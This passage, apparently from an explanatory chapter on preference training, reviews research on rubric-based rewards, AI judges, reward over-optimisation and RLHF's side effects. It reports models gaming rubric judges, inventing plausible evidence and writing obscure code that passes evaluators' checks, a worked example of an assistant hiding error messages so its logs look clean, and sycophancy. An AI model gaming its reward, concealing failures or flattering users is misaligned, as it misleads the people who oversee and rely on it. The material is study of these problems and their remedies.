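The weights add up to 12, ignoring the minus sign. Reply B earns all 12 points and scores 1, while reply A scores 0. A blank reply would score 4/12, or 0.33, for not promising a refund. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, instead subtracts points for undesirable items and divides by the total for the desirable ones. Under that formula, a blank reply scores 0 and reply A scores −4/8, or −0.5.

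For HealthBench, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, each weighted from −10 to 10. A criterion might reward telling a patient to call an ambulance, or penalise stating a dose without asking about other medicines. The physicians chose the criteria and weights, so the judge only has to apply them.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI turned such lists into a training signal. Their model scored roughly 30% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's single overall mark for each answer. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the gain shows that the model learned to meet written criteria, as intended, but not what happened to qualities that nobody had written down.

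Good rubrics are expensive. Dzieza describes a Mercor project in which writing one request, its ideal answer and a checklist took several hours. If that takes four hours at $150 an hour, it costs $600, compared with $75 for three specialists to judge a pair of answers. The rubric can score any number of answers to its request, while a comparison covers only two. But the medical training set that Mahmoud and colleagues used contains 12,519 requests, and at $600 each the rubrics would have cost about $7.5 million. They took theirs from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. This is much cheaper, but it means that AI determines what counts as a good answer as well as whether an answer meets the criteria.

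### Meeting the criteria without doing the job

Training on a rubric rewards whatever the judge accepts, and judges make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each of two judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields but costs a lot more to run. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked how many of the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met were rejected by the whole panel.

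| Share of new credits that the panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, first check | 39% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, end of training | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, throughout | 15–21% | 19–28% |

With the weaker judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The rise in the share of rejected credits is better evidence of a problem than the high starting figures. An inconsistent judge will sometimes reject a borderline criterion at one check and accept it at the next, so newly accepted criteria will include many errors even if the model has learned nothing. Such inconsistency wouldn't explain the 26-point rise in medicine.

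The errors fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In 36% of cases, the judge passed an answer that met only some of a criterion's requirements. For instance, if a criterion required an answer to recommend a blood test and explain why, an answer that only recommended the test might pass. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or anything on the right topic. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

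A better judge reduces such errors but can't account for what the rubric omits. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to most criteria rewarding the presence of something. A model can meet more of these criteria by writing more, but each added claim may be wrong. They describe this evidence as correlational.

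HealthBench scores kept rising to the end of training with the stronger judge, and fell back only with the weaker one. A developer who relied on HealthBench would have wrongly concluded that the stronger judge had solved the problem.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger effect in medical consultations. After training on a rubric, the model's score for covering the listed items rose by five points, but its score for appropriateness fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. This happened with models of two sizes and in every repeated run. Judges from two AI companies then compared answers without seeing any rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all of them. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a smaller loss, so a developer who tests with such a judge may miss much of the harm.

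All these verdicts come from AI judges, and the judges without a rubric could have their own biases, such as favoring short answers. Doctors should compare the same answers before anyone concludes that rubric training made the model a worse consultant. Still, judges from several companies reached similar verdicts in two separate projects.

The shop's rubric has the same gap. A reply could give the parcel's location, the arrival date and the instructions for the fee in three cold sentences, add ten paragraphs of delivery policy, and still score 1, the same as reply B. The shop could add criteria for warmth and length, but the model would then learn the easiest phrases that the judge counts as warm.

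### Repairing rubrics and judges

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random noise.

The bias might favour long answers, flattery, or answers that assert their own quality, for example by claiming to cover every point. As with human raters, asking the judge again averages out the noise but not the bias. If an honest answer has a true quality of 0.8, and a boastful one has a true quality of 0.6 plus a bias of 0.3, training will favour the boastful one. In practice nobody observes true quality, bias and noise separately, so developers have to compare the training judge with something else.

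*Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another family, on requests unlike those in training. Suppose the training judge passes eight of ten equally weighted criteria and the stronger judge rejects two of those eight. The scores are then 0.8 and 0.6. If the gap grows during training, the model may be exploiting the training judge's quirks. The paper's remedy, rubric dropout, is to leave out some criteria at random at each step. The parcel rubric might omit the fee at one step and the arrival date at the next, so the model can't settle on an answer that suits one fixed list. This may make the judge's quirks harder to exploit, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the full rubric.

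*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric earlier, before training starts. The developers of the shop's model could do something similar by hand if they tried to write a bad reply that gets full marks. They could think of the cold reply with ten paragraphs of policy in a few minutes, and it would show them what the rubric was missing.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns the criteria. In all four training runs, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them, whereas the weak judge's score kept climbing almost to the end. The method saves the cost of three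 expensive judges, but it also depends on the rubric, so it would not detect answers getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

### When a program can check the answer

For mathematics and much of coding, developers can use a cheaper signal called a verifiable reward. A program gives 1 to an answer that matches the known solution, or to code that passes a set of tests, and 0 to anything else. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from, so developers need problems that the model can sometimes solve.

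These rewards displaced preferences in such fields partly because human judgments are expensive. If people took three minutes per answer and earned $20 an hour, judging all two million answers that Ziegler and colleagues sampled for one policy would have cost $2 million. A program can check that many answers to mathematics problems directly. People can also tire while reading a long proof, or prefer the more confident of two wrong answers. A reward model trained on their judgments might reproduce the resulting errors, but a program that checks answers doesn't make them.

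Higher scores after training with a verifiable reward still need checking. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research in which models improved substantially even when the reward had little to do with whether their answers were right. Part of the gain may therefore come from training bringing out habits the model already had. Tests can also be incomplete. If they never include an empty file, training doesn't reward the model for handling one.

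A program needs a definite answer to check against, and many tasks don't have one. It can't check whether a customer who has had two late deliveries would find a reply dismissive. Even when there is an answer key, as in the infertility study, the program may penalise a reasonable answer that differs from it.

### The decisions left to people

Suppose the shop uses all of these. A program checks dates and refunds, an AI judge applies a rubric, and people compare only the closest pairs. The shop might then need a few hundred human judgments instead of 5,000. But somebody has to choose the tests, write the criteria, set their weights and instruct the judge, and their mistakes do much more harm than a rater's. A rater who wrongly prefers reply A adds one bad label among thousands, but if the person who writes the rubric forgets that some customers have already complained twice, every reply the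 model practises on will be scored without taking that into account.

The money saved on comparisons would probably be best spent on those few decisions. Three experienced agents could spend two days writing criteria, arguing about the weights and trying to get the judge to accept bad replies. Their 48 hours of work would cost $1,920 at $40 an hour. At the earlier rate, another $1,000 would pay ordinary raters who haven't seen the rubric to compare 1,000 pairs of finished replies. If the raters prefer the old model while the rubric score rises, the agents have left something out of the rubric.

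## What happens when a learned preference score is pushed too far

A reward model can mislead training much as a rubric with a missing criterion can. Even when careful raters supplied the comparisons, its score can keep rising after the answers start getting worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

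### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of its training. Suppose the shop's reward model picks the reply that raters preferred in 90% of these pairs, but badly overrates about one reply in 1,000, such as one containing an invented update from the courier. A test of 500 pairs contains 1,000 replies, so it would include about one overrated reply, which would hardly affect the measured accuracy. But if the shop samples 1,000 replies to a message and sends the one with the highest score, the sample has a 63% chance of including an overrated reply, which the shop would then probably send.

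Reinforcement learning also finds such replies, and more often as β, the weight on the KL penalty, falls. If the overrated reply scores 2 points above all the others, the best policy produces it 0.7% of the time with β = 1, 5% with β = 0.5 and 75% with β = 0.25. A developer who had found the first two settings harmless could easily fail to anticipate the jump at the third.

The worst errors tend to involve kinds of answers that raters seldom saw, since more judgments of them would have corrected the score. The reward model in the second summarisation project had a milder error of this sort. Stiennon and colleagues tested it on pairs of summaries, each an original and a version that people had improved with small edits. The model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, however,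 the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training a policy on that score can push it towards longer summaries than people want.

### The first demonstration

The same project demonstrated over-optimisation early on, using human judges to measure it. The researchers trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using different KL penalties, and raters compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement while the raters liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point (nats are the unit when the logarithms are natural), and its summaries were garbled,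 misspelled rants.

ROUGE, which measures word overlap, was a worse target than the reward model. When the researchers picked summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

### Measuring the whole curve

Tracing such a curve in detail takes far more human judgments than most projects can pay for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

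They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling has a known KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

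Here *a* describes how quickly quality improves at first, and *b* describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The table applies the first formula with invented values, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
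| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at about 147 samples and disappears at twice the distance at which it peaks. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, and 16 samples already give 90% of the possible gain, so stopping too early loses little of the gain here.

In the formula for reinforcement learning, quality peaks when log d = a/b − 1, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gain falls to zero at about 148 nats. Reinforcement learning generally moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

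Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised quality, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

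If the learned score were true quality plus independent random noise, and both were normally distributed with the same spread, half of any rise in the score would be real improvement and quality would never fall. The actual errors must therefore be different. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

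Because a model supplied the labels, the experiment leaves out the mistakes people make when judging answers. A real project has those as well.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the original policy. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would have. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

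*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a penalty can fail much worse when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the original policy writes a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10 points, while the KL divergence that determines the penalty is only 0.006 nats. The other 999 answers are no better than before. With light-tailed errors, large overratings are exponentially rarer. If the original probability of that answer were e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, writing it once in a thousand times would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

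The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked at two open reward models, and most of the evidence suggested light tails. They searched for inputs that one of these models overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points of reward, which is very little for 13 nats of divergence.

That is reassuring about only one kind of failure. Their proof that optimisation keeps improving quality when errors are light-tailed assumes that the errors are independent of quality, which they say seems to be false in practice. Capping the score also prevents enormous overratings, but ordinary over-optimisation can still happen, as it does with rubric scores between 0 and 1.

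### DPO overshoots too

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons with DPO, IPO and a third method, using seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. When β let the models drift far from their starting point, they usually did best after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of a single pass through the data. Larger models and those trained with IPO were less prone to this.

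The DPO loss can stay low while probability moves to answers that nobody compared, as the earlier three-answer example suggested. Rafailov and colleagues observed this with DPO and the other two methods in a small artificial task.

They also found that neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers predicted which version wrote better summaries. A team using DPO therefore can't find the turning point from its training charts. Penalising length didn't remove the problem.

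### Evidence from newer models

These experiments used models that are now old, but the pattern has held up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√(the smaller of K and log M),

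where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Past a certain point, then, letting the policy drift further brings no benefit without more data, and more data helps very slowly. If the gain followed this formula exactly, going from 5,000 comparisons to 50,000 would raise it by about 13%. For the shop, at the earlier rate of a dollar per comparison, that would cost another $45,000.

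The exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slow pace. With the smallest reward models, a formula using log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test what happens during policy training.

*Rubric Dropout* trained models to maximize rubric scores from a cheap AI judge. On hard medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the cheap judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The model's answers had become less varied and more formulaic. The stronger judge, which supplied the reference scores, was also an AI, but excessive strictness alone would have lowered its scores throughout training rather than making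 them rise and then fall.

The behavior a policy learns depends on what the reward model can't detect. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), policies trained against one reward model invented specific details, while policies trained against another deflected the question. A developer who fixes one problem may therefore face a different one after changing reward models.

### Stopping early, ensembles and fresh comparisons

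The simplest remedy is to stop training sooner. In the science experiment, the untreated model averaged 50.4% on the stronger judge's score over the last third of training. Leaving out criteria at random raised that average to 57.4%, but the untreated model had reached 67.5% at its best checkpoint. The 67.5% is slightly inflated because it is the highest of about 30 measurements, but stopping near the peak would still have helped more than leaving out criteria did. Stopping there requires a trustworthy check during training, and the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the cheaper one.

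A reward ensemble makes errors harder to exploit. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, from different random starts, and uses the lowest of their scores, so an answer gets an inflated score only if every model overrates it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that cautious scoring of this kind practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved results by up to 70%. With PPO, it reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing quality.

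An ensemble of reward models can't correct an error that all its members share. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that this is why ensembles reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in later training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, however, an ensemble drawn from different model families left judged quality lower than doing nothing, and so did a length penalty. Random audits worked better, provided they were frequent and mild. Checking one answer in five and deducting 1 point has the same expected penalty as checking one in 50 and deducting 10, but the rare, severe audits barely helped.

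Collecting new comparisons of the policy's current answers addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a team covers the same total distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model for each, the gain rises by b × d × log k. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 8, the predicted gain is 1.3 for one round and 5.8 for four, assuming every round works as well as the first.

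*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that over-optimisation decreased with each round of retraining the reward model, but the improvements levelled off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the safest choice, although it left less room for improvement. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also describes diminishing returns from repeated retraining. Three rounds would be a reasonable plan for the shop, with the 5,000 comparisons divided among them. Very small rounds are risky because Gao and colleagues' reward models did poorly on fewer than 2,000 comparisons, though each new reward model can also use data from earlier rounds.

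### Losing other skills

Preference tuning can damage abilities that the comparisons never test. Besides mixing in pretraining text, the InstructGPT team tried a much stronger KL penalty, but the penalty did not fully restore the lost test scores and made the answers less preferred. Yong Lin and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), used a simpler repair: they averaged the model's parameters from before and after RLHF. This balanced preferred answers and retained skills better than the other methods they tried. Averaging takes little enough compute that a small team can test several mixing proportions.

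A specialised model can lose many abilities without harm, but it may also lose one the job needs, such as the ability to estimate how likely its answers are to be right. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 gave to its answers on a set of exam questions differed from its actual accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. After preference tuning and the rest of its later training, the gap was about seven points. That would matter to a clinic that sends uncertain cases to a doctor, even if patients liked the answers more. The shop should also test rare cases that its raters hardly ever saw, such as complaints in French.

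### Losing variety

Preference training makes a model's answers less varied, partly by design. It moves probability towards high-scoring answers, so the further it goes, the fewer answers remain likely. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) models but gave much less varied answers.

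*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) proposes another cause, which is that raters favour familiar text. When two answers had equal scores for correctness, raters tended to prefer the one that a base model considered more probable. If familiarity adds α × log ref(y) to an answer's reward, where ref(y) is its original probability, the best policy raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. When α equals β, three equally good answers with original probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% end up at 91%, 7% and 2%.

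The evidence suggests that raters are biased toward familiar wording, but it isn't conclusive. Equally correct answers can differ in other ways, and familiar wording may be easier to read, which would be a good reason to prefer it.

Researchers disagree about how much variety this destroys. Zhang and colleagues think much of it is only hidden. When they asked models for several answers at once, each with its probability, variety in creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. Thom Lake and colleagues argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) that much of the apparent loss comes from removing poor answers and from combining points that a base model would have spread over several answers. Kirk's team measured what users get when they ask the same thing repeatedly. These findings are compatible, because a model may still be able to write many different answers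 but almost never do so when asked for one at a time.

The replies customers receive matter most to the shop. Uniform replies about refund rules are useful, but a customer with three late parcels will notice getting the same apology three times. Uniformity could do more harm to a company that writes advertisements or fiction, which should try asking the model for several options before paying for more training.

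### Finding the turning point on a small budget

A small team can look for the peak by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and having people judge them. The shop might save five, after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of training, spaced more closely at the start because DPO can peak so early. Each checkpoint answers the same 200 fresh messages. Raters who did not supply the training comparisons then compare each reply with the SFT model's, without knowing which model wrote which. At the earlier rate, these 1,000 comparisons cost $1,000.

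With 200 comparisons, each win rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A fall from 65% to 50% would be noticeable, but a fall from 62% to 58% could be chance. The shop could then spend another $400 to compare the two best checkpoints directly on 400 new messages, which would narrow the margin to about five points. If they still look equal, the earlier one is the better choice, because it has usually drifted less and so is less likely to have lost skills and variety.

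The shop can use some free measurements to tell when to bring in the raters sooner. It can track the average length of replies and how often they open with the same words, and it can sample 20 replies to one message and count how many are nearly identical. It can also rerun its tests of French complaints and refund rules at every checkpoint. A sudden change in any of these while the reward is climbing is a good reason to pause training and read 50 replies.

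## When people prefer the worse answer

Raters comparing checkpoints will catch over-optimisation only if they prefer the better replies. Sometimes they don't, and then a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still push training in the wrong direction. A rater may miss a mistake that more time or knowledge would have revealed, or may enjoy an answer that harms them. An answer may also benefit one person at another's expense, as when a sales message persuades a customer to buy something unsuitable. Collecting more comparisons solves none of these problems, because the comparisons already record what people chose.

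### Errors that raters miss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program that counted as correct only if it passed every test, with 34 tests on average.

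The models had 7 billion parameters and had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the task. For reading, the researchers then trained one version using a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another using a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

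For the final evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more money for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
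| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first column, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

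After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for one answer, whereas before it had sometimes defended both. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's earlier program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues used the full check as the reward instead, accuracy improved and evaluators' false acceptances rose much less, which suggests the reward was the problem.

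### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward was worse than the original paper had suggested. During training, the program cut each passage to about 480 tokens, which made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The reward models weren't given the passage. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but can hardly learn to answer correctly.

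The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code.

According to the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the passage from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why a developer would also hide it from the policy.

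The critique also leaves questions open. When the critics restored the old cuts but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The original result therefore also depended partly on the older model or on other small changes. The critics didn't repeat the test with human evaluators, and the remaining wrong answers may have become more convincing. Higher accuracy could still make up for that. If 28% of answers were wrong and people accepted 70.2% of those, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and accepted, compared with about 22% before training and 35% after it in the original experiment.

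The original study therefore shows what can happen when a plausible but false answer earns the same reward as a true one. It is weak evidence about how often carefully run training has this effect, and no one seems to have repeated its human evaluation on a current model.

### Why hiding a fault can pay

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that training can reward concealment even with unlimited, careful comparisons. In their model, a rater sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. The rater compares results by how good they probably are given that belief, so the reward model learns this expected value instead of the true one.

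Suppose an assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log that stays empty unless something goes wrong. The assistant can also redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. The rater believes that an empty log means a working program 90% of the time. With invented values for each result, the learned scores would be:

| What happened | What the rater sees | True value | Learned score |
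|---|---|---|---|
| The program works | Empty log | 10 | 9 |
| It fails and the error shows | Error message | 2 | 2 |
| It fails and the error is hidden | Empty log | 0 | 9 |

A visible failure is worth 2 because the user can at least look for a remedy. If half of all installations fail, an assistant that shows its errors has an average true value of 6 and an average learned score of 5.5. An assistant that hides them has an average true value of 5 and an average learned score of 9. Training favours the assistant that hides its errors because a hidden failure gets the same learned score as a working program.

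Making the rater more suspicious may not be enough. If the rater correctly learns that half of the empty logs conceal a failure, an empty log still scores 5, compared with 2 for an honest error message. Hiding errors stops raising the score only when the rater believes that at least 80% of empty logs conceal a failure. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how each assistant behaved and so gave the honest one full credit for its empty logs, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

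This kind of concealment is called deceptive inflation. Too much suspicion from the rater can cause the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the assistant prints long, unwanted logs to prove that it did the work. If the same events always look the same to the rater, a policy with the best learned score is provably either truly optimal or guilty of at least one of these faults. The argument also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the same comparisons.

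The proposed remedy is to account for the rater's beliefs when calculating the reward. In four small tests with a simulated rater, this found the best policy three times, once reportedly by luck, while ordinary RLHF never did. The method requires a good model of what raters believe, and it may still be unable to assign different values to two results that look identical. For the software assistant, it would be simpler to keep a log it can't alter, or to run the program after installing it.

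A citation can make a claim look supported when it isn't, if the reader doesn't open it. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. The number of citations influenced users' preferences even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to reward extra citations whether or not they help. An AI judge could check each claim against its source before the raters vote, though that wouldn't show whether the source was right.

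### Giving raters time and help

Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, so Wen's evaluators could read roughly a fifth of the passage in three minutes. When Richard Pang and colleagues introduced the reading test, QuALITY, in 2022, people without a strict time limit answered 93.5% of its four-option questions correctly. They didn't face a model arguing for the wrong answer, so time may not explain all of the difference between them and Wen's evaluators. At $20 an hour, the extra 12 minutes would add $4 to the cost of each judgment.

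Expertise helps only if experts have the time and information to use it. The programmers in Wen's study could read Python and run the code, yet they accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. The study didn't compare evaluators with different levels of skill, so it doesn't show how much better professional software engineers would have done.

Another option is to have a model point out possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones. But Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such help doesn't test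 it on subtle errors that mislead people, where raters need it most.

Debate gives the rater arguments from both sides. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models defend opposite answers to QuALITY questions before a judge who couldn't read the passage. The debaters could quote from it, and a program checked whether the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. An earlier study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from short debates on the same test, so the format and the quality of the debaters matter. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training with AI feedback, where an AI replaces the human rater.

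The results for critics and human judges come from models that are now old. Newer models should be better at finding faults, but they may make mistakes that are harder to explain to a rater in a few minutes. Neither a critic nor a debate will help with a fault that every participant overlooks.

### Answers people enjoy

Giving raters more time may not help much when they understand an answer and simply like it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

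Those assistants are three years old, but the behaviour persists in newer models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that in a study of 17 models, alignment tuning, the later training meant to make a model behave as its developers want, increased sycophancy. Larger models and those trained for reasoning were less prone to it. Alignment tuning usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as preference tuning, so this result alone doesn't show which stage caused the increase.

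Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how flattering advice affects the person who receives it. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every writer to be at fault, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

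The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person the forum had judged wrong, and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do or to avoid doing so.

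| Effect of flattering advice, on scales from 1 to 7 | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the flattering advice about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may be one reason they made users less willing to apologise.

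Training on these ratings would reward the advice that made people surer of themselves and less willing to make peace. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do straight after reading or talking, not what they did. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, and some users may have been right to stand firm. The effects were also much smaller there than with the imagined quarrels.

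In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive the answers. For instance, a researcher may count a polite opening as flattery even though the user barely notices it and takes the correction that follows seriously.

### When preference training adds flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes this behaviour more common. They consider questions that reveal a user's false belief, which the model can either agree with or correct. With light training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

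Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Under the formula for the best policy, the model agrees 41% of the time after training with β = 1, and 76% with the weaker KL penalty of β = 0.25. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time reaches just 7% at β = 0.25, so a model that strongly favors the correct answer before training is less likely to agree with the mistake afterward.

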